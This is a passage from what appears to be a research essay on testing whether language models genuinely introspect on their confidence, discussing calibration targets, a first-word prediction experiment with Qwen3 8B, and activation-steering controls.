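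With corrected targets, even a perfect report would usually give a $\beta$ other than 1. If the original labels were 70% for answers with 90% agreement and 40% for answers with 50% agreement, the stated confidence should fall by 30 points when agreement falls by 40.

In a related experiment, Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to start its replies to 500 prompts with randomly assigned words, then asked it what its first word would be. It learned to predict the words without ever training on that question. Association could explain this, because the prompt might make the trained word more likely whatever the model is asked about it. The researchers also restricted its answers to the 50 possible words, which made the words easier to predict. Association is a less likely explanation in the confidence experiment, since the further training would contain no percentages for the model to repeat.

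Even then, the model could state low confidence without any access to its current uncertainty, because training on conflicting answers might have marked the question as disputed. To rule this out, researchers could temporarily change the activations, but not the weights, so that B becomes more likely during one reply. They would also need a control that changes the activations by the same amount without altering the balance between A and B. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether the model lowered its confidence just because something unusual had happened, as in the tests of concept injection.

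Researchers could also run the experiment in reverse, by training the model to give a false answer 90% of the time on questions where its answers used to vary. An introspective model would report more confidence in the false answer. A model that judged only the question's difficulty would still report its earlier, lower confidence, which would be more useful to the user because the answer is false.
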